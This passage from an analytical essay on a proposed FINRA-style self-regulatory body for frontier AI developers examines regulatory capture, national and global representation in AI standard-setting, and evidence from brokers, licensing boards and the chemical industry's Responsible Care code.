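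Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, expects members of a self-regulatory body to want their rivals scrutinised, since any given rule costs some developers more than others. This motive is stronger when there are few firms. If the body keeps one of three equal firms off the market and the other two divide its customers, each of them sells 50 per cent more. Among 3,000 firms, the gain would be 0.03 per cent. But a firm that reports a rival this year can expect the rival to report it next year, so three firms could just as well leave one another alone.

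### Money, expertise and scrutiny

A body with few members also depends more on each firm that funds it. If three firms contribute equally to a budget of $90 million, one departure removes $30 million, and the remaining two must each pay $45 million to make up the loss. That increase could tempt a second firm to leave. With 3,000 equal contributors, one departure would cost the body only $30,000. If the largest firm pays more than an equal share, as Olson's theory predicts, its departure would leave an even larger gap. This dependence can affect the body's decisions even if no firm threatens to leave, because the staff can work out how much money they would lose.

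Compulsory membership removes the simplest form of the threat. Thomas would go further and fund his proposed body through a charge on the companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. The law would set a minimum and a maximum rate. This would weaken any one developer's influence over the budget, though perhaps by less than it seems, because Google sells computing power and develops frontier models, while Microsoft and Amazon, which also sell computing power, own stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic.

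Independent experts are harder to find when there are few firms. A body that oversees thousands of firms can usually hire people from companies it is not examining. When there are three, most people who know how to train a frontier model work for the firm under examination or one of its two rivals. The rivals' staff have the skill and the motive to find faults, but no developer will want to show them its unreleased models. An examiner who offends one company may also lose a third of the obvious future employers. Hiring is also expensive. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year.

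With many firms, a regulator can check what one firm says against what the others do. If a brokerage says a safeguard would take a year to install, the regulator can look at how long it took a few hundred similar brokerages. With only three developers, the regulator has very few comparisons, and all three may have the same reason to exaggerate. Penalties are also harder to impose, because suspending one of three suppliers disrupts a large part of the market.

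The best counterargument is that a dozen firms are much easier to watch than thousands. A body with 120 examiners could assign ten to each of twelve developers, but with 3,000 firms each examiner would have to cover 25. Thomas would initially cover developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Only a handful of models on the market meet that threshold, so examiners could study each in depth. Journalists and legislators can also follow a dozen companies by name, and a rule that favours one of them is hard to present as routine.

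This seems right but incomplete. Firms are easier to monitor when there are few of them, but that doesn't ensure that anyone has both the motive to monitor them and access to the evidence. The public has as much difficulty paying for a watchdog as it has paying for a lobbyist. A well-funded supervisory agency could solve that problem within one country, but it would act on behalf of that country's residents.

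### A supervisor that counts only its own residents

In the five-developer example, a weak rule brings the firms $10 billion and costs humanity $80 billion, or $10 a person. Suppose all five firms are American and a US agency decides on the rule. Its officials are honest and ignore lobbyists, but they count only gains and losses to US residents. About 4 per cent of humanity lives in the United States, so the agency weighs $3.2 billion of harm against $10 billion of gain and approves the rule. If Congress told the agency to serve Americans, this is not capture under the strict definition, because no firm has diverted the agency from the public interest as the law defines it. Safeguards against lobbying would not have changed the decision.

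The calculation assumes that the harm falls equally on everyone, that the whole gain stays in the United States, and that a dollar for a shareholder counts the same as a dollar for anyone else. Let H be the worldwide harm and G the gain, and let s and g be the shares of each that fall within the country. The agency approves the rule when

gG > sH.

The decision is sensitive to some of these assumptions.

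| Change to the example | Harm counted | Gain counted | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.2 billion | $10 billion | Approve |
| Residents suffer three times as much each | $9.6 billion | $10 billion | Approve, narrowly |
| Only 30 per cent of the gain stays in the country | $3.2 billion | $3 billion | Reject, narrowly |
| The harm is ten times as large everywhere | $32 billion | $10 billion | Reject |
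| The developers' home has 17 per cent of humanity, like China or India | $13.6 billion | $10 billion | Reject |
| The agency counts harm abroad at a tenth of its value | $10.9 billion | $10 billion | Reject |

If Americans bear 4 per cent of the harm and receive the whole gain, the agency makes the wrong choice for the world only when the worldwide harm is between $10 billion and $250 billion. Below that range, the weak rule does more good than harm overall. Above it, the harm to Americans alone outweighs the gain, so the agency has reason to reject the rule. A national supervisor that counts only domestic effects should therefore still object to the worst catastrophes, provided it foresees them, but it would accept medium-sized harms that fall mostly on other countries.

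A government can protect its residents from bad products by setting its own conditions for selling them. It can do much less about a cyberattack or an engineered disease that begins in another country, so people abroad depend on the supervisor in the developer's home country most for risks like these.

American regulators have faced a similar choice over climate change. In 2017 the Environmental Protection Agency stopped counting damage outside the United States when it estimated the cost of carbon emissions. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2020 that the new estimates were about one-seventh of the old ones.

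### Who gets heard in a global standards body

People abroad have few ways to correct a decision like this. They cannot vote for the legislators who write the agency's mandate. Thomas's proposal would deny votes and board seats even to foreign firms that must follow the body's rules, and it reserves no seats for the foreign public. Foreigners can sometimes sue in American courts, but the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign citizens outside US territory have no rights under the Constitution. Anyone who sues a federal agency must also show a concrete, personal injury, and a slightly higher risk of disaster that everyone on earth shares will rarely qualify. US agencies accept written comments from anyone, but few people in Lagos or Dhaka belong to a group that follows agency dockets.

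*The New Global Rulers* (2011), by Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, examines who prevails in international standards bodies. It covers the International Accounting Standards Board, a private body whose rules more than 100 countries use, and ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, the two private organisations that produce most international product standards. A new standard costs a company little if it already works that way, while its competitors must pay to change. Companies therefore gain a great deal by learning early what a committee is planning and by presenting a common position while the draft can still be changed.

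Büthe and Mattli argued that both advantages depend on how well a country's own standards system fits the international one. In accounting, Britain and the United States each had a central private standard-setter with close links to the international board, and their companies did better than French and German ones. American companies were at a disadvantage in product standards, where they more often learned of proposals too late to influence them. The United States had hundreds of competing standards bodies, while European countries typically had one central organisation to gather views and take them to ISO. American market power was the same in both fields, so it cannot explain the difference.

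Much of their evidence comes from surveys in which companies in the United States and western Europe reported their own influence, so it shows more clearly which firms win than how the public fares. Still, it suggests that the first drafts of an AI standard will matter a great deal. The three companies planning SAFA are all American. If they start from their own testing practices, as seems natural, developers elsewhere will bear most of the cost of changing.

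Existing AI standards work gives little reason to expect wider participation. The European committee that drafts standards under the AI Act formally admits academics and civil society groups, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports that few take part, often because they lack money or do not know that they can. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) reports that underrepresented groups include small firms, Indigenous communities and "Global Majority" countries, mainly in Africa, Asia and Latin America. *Agentic AI* (2026) examines the governance of the Model Context Protocol, a widely used method of connecting AI agents to outside tools. The project publishes its decisions and the discussions behind them, but user groups have no formal standing and affected parties have no procedure for contesting them.

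### The all-affected principle

Democratic theorists have long debated whether foreigners are entitled to more than this. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, illustrate the problem with a novel in which a Texas billionaire shoots sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet, which helps some countries and harms others. If Americans gained on balance and approved, the losers abroad would have no democratic way to object. The all-affected principle holds that people should be able to influence any decision that affects them, so it would entitle those losers to a say.

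In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin (2007) argues that the principle can't be applied by looking at a decision's actual effects. Whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who the voters are. He therefore proposes including everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. In practice, this would give everybody in the world a vote, through representatives, on almost everything. That sounds more reasonable for a technology whose failures could reach every country than for a town's parking rules.

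*The All Affected Principle* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) defends weighting each person's vote by how much a decision affects them. If the stakes in the five-developer example were measured in money, the firms would hold one ninth of the votes and the public eight ninths. The weak rule would then fail if most of the public took part.

Robert Dahl, the political scientist who gave the principle its best-known modern wording, saw the difficulty. A Latin American friend had told him, half seriously, that his people should vote in US elections because the results affected them so much. Giving a vote to everyone affected would add billions of voters and leave Americans with little control over their own government. Anna Stilz adds that a group governs itself only if its members share some values and priorities, which outsiders with votes may not share. She also doubts that a global electorate would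 have the information and media it needs to defend its interests.

Other critics accept that foreigners' interests matter but deny that this settles who should decide. Laura Valentini, who was in Britain as a non-citizen during the Brexit referendum, thinks she deserved some say in it because she contributed to the country's shared institutions. She does not think being affected by the result was enough by itself. Joseph Carens, writing on immigration, considers the content of a decision more important than who takes part in making it.

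A rival principle would give votes only to people bound by the law. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find faults in even its best version. Applied to an American AI body, the principle would awkwardly give foreign developers that must obey the rules a stronger claim to a vote than foreign citizens who merely bear the risk.

Valentini's and Carens's objections leave room for a more modest remedy, which is to require a supervisor by law to consider harm abroad without giving anyone there a vote. Fung and Gray treat such duties as a weaker, passive kind of influence, but in the five-developer example a weak duty is enough, because the agency rejects the rule if it counts just nine cents of each dollar foreigners lose. However, agencies can neglect a duty that nobody can enforce.

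### Administrative law without a world government

Legal scholars have looked for ways to enforce duties of this kind across borders. In *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law*, Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart (2005) define the field as the rules and practices that hold global regulatory bodies to account. The rules concern whether a body works openly, hears the people affected, gives reasons, stays within its powers and allows its decisions to be reviewed. These bodies range from the UN Security Council to private organisations such as ISO. National law tends to treat private bodies as clubs, but Kingsbury and colleagues argue that some do work of such public importance that the same standards should apply to them. SAFA would be a good candidate for those standards.

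Several of their examples show that outsiders can gain rights without gaining votes. The United States once banned shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles from fishing nets in the way it required. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeals body faulted the American procedure, partly because it gave exporting countries no proper hearing. People can complain to the World Bank's Inspection Panel that a project harms them because the bank has broken its own policies. Private sports bodies give athletes accused of doping a fair hearing partly because national courts might otherwise refuse to recognise their decisions.

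These rights are limited, however. The Inspection Panel can report and recommend but cannot stop a project. It also tests the bank only against the bank's own policies, so a similar panel for AI would help people harmed when a body ignored its rules, but not those harmed because the rules were weak. In the shrimp case, the right to a hearing belonged to governments, whose priorities may differ from those of the people affected. Kingsbury and colleagues themselves reject the idea that global bodies are democratic simply because they answer to states whose governments answer to voters.

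They also raise deeper objections to their own project. Better procedures could make the present distribution of power look legitimate and entrench Northern and Western ideas of good government. Nobody has a convincing account of who "the public" is at the global level, and few courts can review what global bodies do. The least demanding version of global administrative law only keeps an organisation's staff faithful to its founders. At SAFA the founders would be the three companies, so this version could strengthen their control.

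Procedures open to everyone also favour those who can afford to use them. A frontier developer can answer every consultation in detail and on time, but the right to comment is of little use to a consumer group in Nairobi if it has no staff who understand the draft.

### Attempts to widen participation in 2026

A new African centre is trying to supply some of that expertise. On 27 October 2026 Eswatini's national standards authority and the organisation AICE Africa opened an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence in Mbabane. According to The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, it will train regulators and auditors, help bring African experience into global standards and reduce the continent's dependence on outside assessors. The partners also propose a laboratory to test AI systems against African languages, data and infrastructure. allAfrica reports that the centre might also offer certification,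 but would first need validated methods, qualified staff and accreditation. Büthe and Mattli's findings suggest that such an early, organised voice could matter, but the laboratory would have no right to inspect unreleased American models.

The Dumfries House Principles came from a much more exclusive process. King Charles III invited AI leaders to Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a charity that promotes British-American relations, published ten principles on 4 December. Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) describes confidential discussions among people from companies, government and academia. The principles call for human control, for AI that is safe and honest by design, and for a fair division of benefits and burdens. They are voluntary, and IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) notes that they do not aim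 to prescribe a regulatory system.

According to Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026), the text accepts that companies cannot settle absolute limits on biological weapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems among themselves, and that these will require international agreement. The companies may well mean this, but outsiders could not see the drafts or comment on them, so the process included the affected public less than global administrative law would require even of a private club.

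China's answer is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a body made up of states. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to create it in Shanghai on 16 July, and eight more joined soon afterwards. At a conference in the city the next day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). WAICO is open to any state, and its members are mostly in Asia, Africa and Latin America. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* cites a Chinese estimate that they cover nearly half of the world's population. The populations of the countries it lists add up to closer to two-fifths, and more than two-fifths of those people live in China.

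WAICO gives governments that rarely influence AI standards a place to meet, and its priorities include training and technical cooperation. It is less clear whether it will give them influence over rules. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards work, notes that most members have limited technical capacity and leaves open whether they will simply adopt Chinese-led standards. The United States is not a member, so WAICO has no authority over the developers in the five-firm example.

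Britain hopes to bring both powers into one agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN in September that he wanted one set of global principles and standards for frontier AI. He has since proposed a "Manchester Compact", which G20 leaders would adopt at a summit on 27–28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists his four safeguards: human control, duties on developers to disclose risks and report incidents, independent assessment of how companies manage those risks, and public benefit.

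Roughly two-thirds of humanity lives in G20 countries. If their governments counted only their own residents, they would together weigh about $53 billion of harm against the developers' $10 billion gain and reject the weak rule. But the G20 works by consensus and cannot bind its members, so the country that keeps the gain could still refuse to go along. When more than 20 leaders, most of them European, called for binding safety measures at a UN meeting in September, neither the United States nor China endorsed the call, according to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026). President Trump told the meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in AI.

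## Statistical evidence from other industries: comments, board seats and industry codes

If Olson and Stigler are right, firms will tend to have more influence than the public over government rules, and bodies run by practitioners will tend to be lenient with their own members. Researchers have looked for both patterns by counting comments, board seats, toxic emissions and disciplinary cases. The main studies are American, partly because US agencies publish the comments they receive and US factories must report their emissions.

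### Who comments on federal rules, and who gets their way

A US agency that wants to issue a rule normally publishes a draft, invites written comments from anyone, and then publishes a final version. Researchers can therefore compare what commenters asked for with what the agency changed. In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Yackee and Yackee (2006) did this for more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that only business commenters influenced the final rules, and that their influence grew as businesses made up a larger share of the commenters.

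The rules in this sample averaged at most about 55 comments each, so few of them can have been high-profile disputes. *When Will They Listen?* examined rules with large economic effects and found that agencies made changes on 42 per cent of the issues commenters raised. According to the Mercatus Center, which published the study, agencies rejected 65 per cent of requests for stricter rules and 59 per cent of requests for looser ones. This is a much milder tilt than in the earlier result, but it doesn't quite contradict it, because a company may ask for a stricter rule that burdens its rivals.

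Later work suggests that allies matter as well as comments. Devin Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence* finds that lobbying coalitions succeed more often when they bring in more members of Congress, who disproportionately side with business-led coalitions. Maraam Dwidar told the Niskanen Center, for *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, that agencies respond especially to coalitions of different kinds of organisations. Public-interest groups could gain influence by forming such coalitions, which fits Trumbull's argument about legitimacy.

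The obvious alternative explanation to capture is that businesses send regulators better information. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, studied 90 Environmental Protection Agency rules on toxic air pollution. According to The Regulatory Review's summary, *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*, regulated firms sent the vast majority of the detailed comments, the kind an agency must answer for its rule to survive in court. Groups representing the people the rules protected filed only a few general comments.

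Suppose a refinery shows that nobody can measure emissions as precisely as a draft rule requires, and the agency relaxes the limit. A study of comments would record a win for business, just as it would if the agency had given in to pressure. To tell the two cases apart, somebody would have to judge whether each change made the rule better or worse at its legal purpose, which can't be done by counting comments. Even accurate comments may mislead an agency when one side supplies nearly all of them, since firms have little reason to volunteer facts that hurt their own interests.

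Comparing drafts with final rules also misses any influence that came before the draft. Wagner and her colleagues found that firms dominated the informal meetings with officials too. An industry that had already obtained the draft it wanted would have no changes to request in its comments, so it would appear to have no influence. The comparison can also miss late influence that happens out of public view. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that favours strong regulation, describes a study of lobbying at the White House office that reviews important rules. More lobbying there was associated with larger changes to the rules, and the process tended to favour business.

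### Who sits on licensing boards

Board members vote on the changes that commenters can only request. American states license almost 30 per cent of workers, mostly through boards that set the conditions for entering and practising a trade. After the Supreme Court ruled against North Carolina's dental board in 2015, *Foxes at the Henhouse* (Allensworth, 2017) counted 1,790 such boards in the statutes of all 50 states. The law requires a majority of members on 1,515 of them (85 per cent) to hold a licence that the board itself issues. That count falls to 1,239 (69 per cent) without the boards that license several occupations, none of which has a majority alone.

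These figures are conservative. Allensworth left out state bar associations and voluntary certification schemes, and when a statute did not make clear whether a member needed a licence, she counted that member as an outsider. She also read minutes from more than 80 boards and found that practitioners often had more control than the law required. Connecticut's board for shorthand reporters had left a public member's seat empty for five years. The law does not give practitioners a majority of the six seats on New Jersey's court-reporting board, but they had outnumbered the other members at every meeting since 2014, and at several meetings the only two members present were practitioners. Arkansas gives its acupuncturists a majority of votes by barring one outside member from voting.

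The minutes cover about 5 per cent of boards, and only boards that post them online, so they show that these things happen but not how often. The survey of statutes is close to a full census, but it measures who could control decisions, not what they decided.

Evidence on results comes from research on licensing in general. Allensworth cites an estimate by the economist Morris Kleiner that licensing costs American consumers at least $116 billion a year. Kleiner based his estimate on the higher wages of licensed workers, so it measures money that moves from customers to practitioners. Some of that money might pay for better service. Allensworth calls the effects on quality dubious, and reports a growing consensus among economists that even law and medicine, which need some licensing, are regulated in ways that raise wages without addressing quality. But quality is much harder to measure than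 price, so researchers may have missed some improvements.

This evidence concerns licensing as a whole, including the many requirements that state legislatures write themselves, so it doesn't isolate the effect of who holds the board seats. A direct test would compare practitioner-run boards with independent ones, but there are few independent boards to study. The evidence makes it reasonable to suspect that practitioner-run boards overcharge the public, but it doesn't show how much an independent majority would help.

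Higher prices do not necessarily mean that a board disciplines its members strictly. Vanderbilt Law School's *Why Professional Licensing Doesn't Work* discusses Allensworth's later book, *The Licensing Racket*, and lists poor enforcement and restricted entry among the risks of letting professions regulate themselves. A board can therefore make entry difficult and still be lenient with its existing members.

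### An industry code without penalties

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In 1989 the main US trade association created a code called Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it. The code listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on emissions. Companies graded their own progress without any required outside check, an approach one of the association's board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had never expelled a member for falling short.

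King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the code worked anyway. They used government data on 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and added up each factory's emissions, E. For each branch of the industry in each year, they then estimated E*, the emissions to expect from a factory with that many employees. A factory's relative emissions were

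RE = E − E*,

so a positive score meant that it was dirtier than its peers. They averaged these scores for each firm, giving larger factories more weight, and compared how fast members and non-members improved.

Members improved more slowly than their peers, and they were also larger, better known and dirtier to begin with. The difference in speed was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox gave each firm its own baseline, which removes any fixed difference between firms. With this method, only firms that joined or left during the period provide evidence about the code's effect, and that evidence was limited because membership grew only from 130 firms to 160. King and Lenox are therefore more confident that the code did not speed up improvement than that it slowed it.

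The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Non-members sped up their cuts after 1990, while members continued at about their old pace. One possible reason is that the code drew critics' attention to the firms that had not signed it. A more innocent explanation for the members' record is that they may have reported their emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. The statistical models also explained only a small part of the variation between firms, and the code covered more than emissions.

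#### Adverse selection

The dirtier membership may reflect adverse selection, in which a scheme attracts the firms its organisers least want. Suppose the public judges non-members on their own records but cannot tell members apart, so it treats each member as average. Three firms would lose $10 million, $20 million and $60 million a year to public hostility if judged separately. If all three join, each loses the average, $30 million. The cleanest firm would lose only $10 million outside, so it leaves. The average for the other two rises to $40 million, so the second firm leaves too, and only the dirtiest remains.

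Adverse selection concerns which firms join, while moral hazard arises afterwards, when firms relax because membership protects them from criticism. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) adds the problem of free riding, since the whole industry often suffers when one firm fails to regulate itself.

King and Lenox's evidence for adverse selection is weaker than it first looks. Many of the firms that adopted the code in 1990 had probably joined the trade association years before, for other reasons. King and Lenox found no surge of dirty firms joining or clean firms leaving after that. The members' slow improvement fits moral hazard better, though the test with separate baselines weakens that conclusion too.

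#### Accidents and later reforms

King and Lenox measured emissions and left accidents to future research. A code without penalties might work better for preventing accidents than for reducing emissions, because an explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. A voluntary code may help firms do what already serves their interests, such as sharing advice on preventing explosions, without getting them to spend money to protect others.

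An industry representative told the Duke Chronicle, for *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), that a new management system had since replaced Responsible Care's old codes and that a mandatory security programme now included third-party verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving Responsible Care. He says effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance. The 2000 study examined a code without penalties, so it is a poor guide to industry codes that have them.

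### Eighteen investment bankers

FINRA, the US brokers' SRO, can fine its members and ban them from the industry. Its rules also cover investment bankers, who advise companies on mergers and on raising money. For *The Self-Regulation of Investment Bankers*, Tuch (2015) searched FINRA's monthly disciplinary reports from January 2008 to June 2013 for terms related to investment banking, then read the documents in about 500 cases. FINRA punished 4,116 individuals in that period, of whom 18 were investment bankers. Ten of the 18 had wronged a client. Of the other eight, two were research analysts who had solicited banking business, and the rest had broken registration rules or wronged their employers. None was punished for advice on a public merger or a registered sale of securities, which is investment bankers' most important work.

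FINRA also punished 1,645 firms, seven for misconduct by their investment bankers and another nine for failing to keep confidential banking information from the rest of the firm.

Tuch could not calculate a rate from the 18 cases because FINRA does not publish how many investment bankers it regulates, but the available numbers allow a rough comparison. FINRA oversaw about 630,000 people at the end of 2012 and punished one for every 153 of them over the whole period. At that rate, 18 cases would be normal for a group of about 2,750. The United States almost certainly had more investment bankers than that, so FINRA probably punished them less often than other brokers.

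A low rate still has several possible causes. If V is the number of violations, d the share that FINRA detects and e the share of detected violations that it punishes, then

sanctions = V × d × e.

Eighteen sanctions could result from 18 violations, all detected and punished, or from 3,600 violations, if FINRA detected 5 per cent of them and punished a tenth of those it detected. Capture would reduce the share of detected violations that are punished, and might also reduce the share detected if the body chose not to look. Good behaviour would reduce the number of violations. A count of sanctions cannot distinguish these possibilities, but inspecting a random sample of deals would help.

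Tuch has some evidence that V was not close to zero. Judges in Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, had publicly criticised investment bankers by name for hiding conflicts of interest and manipulating sales. None of those bankers had a FINRA disciplinary record. The criticisms should have given FINRA an easy place to start investigating, although a judge's criticism does not prove that someone broke a FINRA rule.

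The punishments were also too small to make up for their rarity. In the standard economic theory of deterrence, a penalty S must satisfy

p × S = H,

where H is the harm and p the chance of punishment. If FINRA punishes one offence in a hundred, the fine should be a hundred times the harm. In several of the cases, bankers paid between $5,000 and $20,000. Tuch found these sanctions roughly proportionate to the wrongdoing, which would deter people only if FINRA caught nearly everyone.

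Tuch considers five explanations, one of which is capture. FINRA seems to rely heavily on complaints, and it cannot force a banker's client to hand over documents. Its staff know more about selling securities than about mergers. It gives priority to protecting investors, but investment bankers' clients are mostly companies. It may also treat bankers as an elite. When JPMorgan let three unregistered managing directors do banking work, FINRA fined the firm $125,000 and did not name the three. Tuch doubts that lobbying explains the pattern, because the big banks also employ traders and financial advisers and had no obvious reason to seek leniency for investment bankers alone. That seems a fair argument against deliberate capture, but deference to an elite is close to what Kwak calls cultural capture, which does not require lobbying.

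Morrison and Wilhelm (2015) sympathise with Tuch's wish to teach bankers ethics but call his conclusions "contestable", and trace many professional standards in banking to problems of commitment. Tuch himself wants to keep self-regulation and improve it. Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down* (2026) cites his count of 18 bankers as evidence against a FINRA-style AI body that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026. It reports that Tuch called the bankers' self-regulation a failure, but not that he wanted to keep it.

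### From thousands of members to a dozen

An AI body with three to twelve members would be much harder to study in these ways. King and Lenox could compare Responsible Care's members with the roughly nine-tenths of chemical firms that had not joined. If every frontier developer belonged to the same body, researchers would have no similar outsiders to compare them with. They could look for changes after the body began work, but AI models and their risks change so quickly that it would be difficult to tell whether the body had caused them.

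Disciplinary records would also say little for years. Suppose a body with three members punishes nobody in its first five years, and let p be the chance that it punishes a given member in a given year. If each year is independent, the chance of an empty record is

(1 − p)¹⁵,

which stays above 5 per cent until p reaches about 18 per cent. By the usual statistical standard, nobody could distinguish a body that never punishes anyone from one that punishes each member about once every five or six years. With twelve members, the same clean record would rule out any p above about 5 per cent.

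Some of the mechanisms should carry over to AI better than the numbers. Adverse selection depends on outsiders being unable to tell members apart. The public can easily follow three developers by name, so a careful developer has less to fear from sharing a label with a careless one, as long as the body publishes each company's results. If it publishes only that all members meet its standard, the companies will again look alike. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the US nuclear operators' association, which had even fewer members and a government regulator behind it. Another scholar judged that association highly successful. Its small membership may have helped, but a single comparison cannot separate the effect of size from the regulator's.

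The incentive to misuse a board seat is probably stronger in AI. A dentist on a state board gets only a tiny share of what the state's dentists gain from keeping newcomers out, while one of three developers might get a third. But AI developers' interests differ more than those of practitioners in the same trade, so the licensing research is a better guide to how developers would treat newcomers, on whom they may agree, than to how they would treat one another. Allensworth's findings about empty seats and missed meetings apply to AI with fewer caveats, because giving the public a majority of seats does little good if many of them are empty at meetings.

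Complaints are likely to be an even weaker source of cases for an AI body than they were for FINRA. A company that hires an investment banker knows when a deal has gone badly, but people exposed to a slightly higher risk from an AI model may never find out which test its developer skipped. A body that waited for complaints would therefore have very few cases.

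## Case histories: brokers, dentists, nuclear plants, power grids and aircraft

Case histories can sometimes show why a body acted as it did, which counts of comments and penalties seldom do. This is possible because investigators with legal powers have read the internal memos and, in the brokers' case, listened to the phone calls. In each of the five American cases below, it is fairly clear who held the five powers of a rule-making body and how they used them.

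### Brokers: the odd-eighths affair

Much of FINRA's present structure resulted from a scandal at its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). The NASD regulated brokers and also owned the Nasdaq stock market, where dealers called market makers offered to buy each share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. Investors paid the spread, the gap between the dealers' best buying and selling prices. Prices moved in eighths of a dollar, so the smallest possible spread was 12.5 cents.

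Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, examined 100 actively traded stocks. In 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never quoted a price ending in an odd eighth, such as $20⅛. Without odd eighths, the spread could not fall below 25 cents, so an investor who bought and later sold 1,000 shares lost at least $250 to the spread. With odd eighths, the minimum could have been $125.

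Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. On 27 May dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths, and average spreads fell by nearly half, as Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994) showed in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?*

Godek (1996) offered an innocent explanation called preference trading. Brokers often sent orders to a favoured dealer, who matched the best quoted price even if another dealer had offered it, so a dealer who improved a quote won little extra business. This probably explains part of the pattern, but it doesn't easily explain why dealers changed their habits overnight.

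The SEC also had evidence the economists lacked, including thousands of hours of recordings from traders' phone lines. The SEC's *Report Regarding the NASD and the NASDAQ Market* (1996) describes dealers harassing colleagues who had narrowed a spread, or refusing to trade with them. In its complaint, summarised in a notice on GovInfo, the Justice Department called the convention an agreement to fix prices, although its investigators found no express agreement among all the dealers.

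The average Nasdaq stock had eleven dealers, and some had more than fifty. Every dealer could see a rival's quote on the screen and retaliate the same day, which in the standard model is fast enough to sustain an agreement among even fifty firms.

### How the dealers used the five powers

The NASD's by-laws guaranteed member firms a majority on its board. A Trading Committee made up largely of market makers drafted the trading rules. Many of the rule changes it favoured restricted the Small Order Execution System, which automatically filled small orders at market makers' quoted prices. Market makers disliked some brokerages for using the system heavily.

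Dealers also influenced who could join. From 1993, the committee that reviewed applications in New York gave extra scrutiny to firms likely to use the small-order system. It delayed some of their applications and made other firms accept restrictions that were not in the NASD's rules.

The NASD enforced its rules just as unevenly. Its staff could bring a disciplinary case only with permission from a committee of members, which worked like a grand jury. The NASD ran special examinations of the small-order firms, but when dealers broke the rule that they must honour their quotes, it acted only if a victim complained in writing. From 1991 to 1994 it brought six such cases against the larger firms that also belonged to the New York Stock Exchange. It brought 13 in 1995, once it knew the SEC was concerned.

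The NASD's commercial interests made the problem worse. Its managers worried about wide spreads mainly because companies might move their listings to the New York Stock Exchange. They described members as customers and asked them to evaluate individual examiners. One contract with an outside economist let the NASD pay $1,000 to block publication of the results.

By 1990 the NASD knew of facts pointing to the convention. In June 1992 one of its senior executives wrote a memo that noted the missing odd eighths and the peer pressure on dealers who narrowed spreads, and recommended protecting those dealers. Managers received the memo but investigated nobody. After the 1994 study, they publicly denied the problem and commissioned research to discredit the finding.

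Of the five cases, the NASD case comes closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. A statute defined the public interest, the NASD's rules and enforcement departed from it for years, and the SEC documented how the dealers caused this. However, the NASD settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them. The capture was both corrosive and entry-barrier, since the dealers escaped the rules that applied to them while tightening those on their rivals.

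The reforms changed most of the five powers. People from outside the industry gained a majority on the board, and the NASD moved regulation and the stock market into separate subsidiaries. Member committees lost their veto over disciplinary cases. Professional hearing officers began to preside over the hearing panels, although industry members kept a majority on each. The NASD also committed $100 million over five years to surveillance and enforcement.

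### FINRA today

FINRA took over in 2007, when the NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. It had 3,184 member firms at the end of 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA industry snapshot shows broker headcount growth as dual registration dominates* (2026). That year, 163 firms left and 98 joined.

FINRA's board has 22 seats, with 11 for public governors, 10 for industry governors and one for the chief executive. FINRA's *Composition and Qualifications of the Board* requires public governors to outnumber industry ones. The public governors hold only half the votes, however, so they need the chief executive's vote for a majority. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors. The 2,832 small firms elect three, the large firms three and the mid-size firms one. The board appoints everyone else, including the public governors, from candidates picked by its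 own nominating committee, and investors have no vote.

The *FINRA Governance Review* by PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, objects that many public governors join the board after long careers in the securities industry. This is partly true of the 2026 board. Its public governors include a former finance chief of the investment bank Piper Sandler and a retired technology chief of Morgan Stanley, but also two former SEC division directors and the general counsel of a Texas teachers' pension fund.

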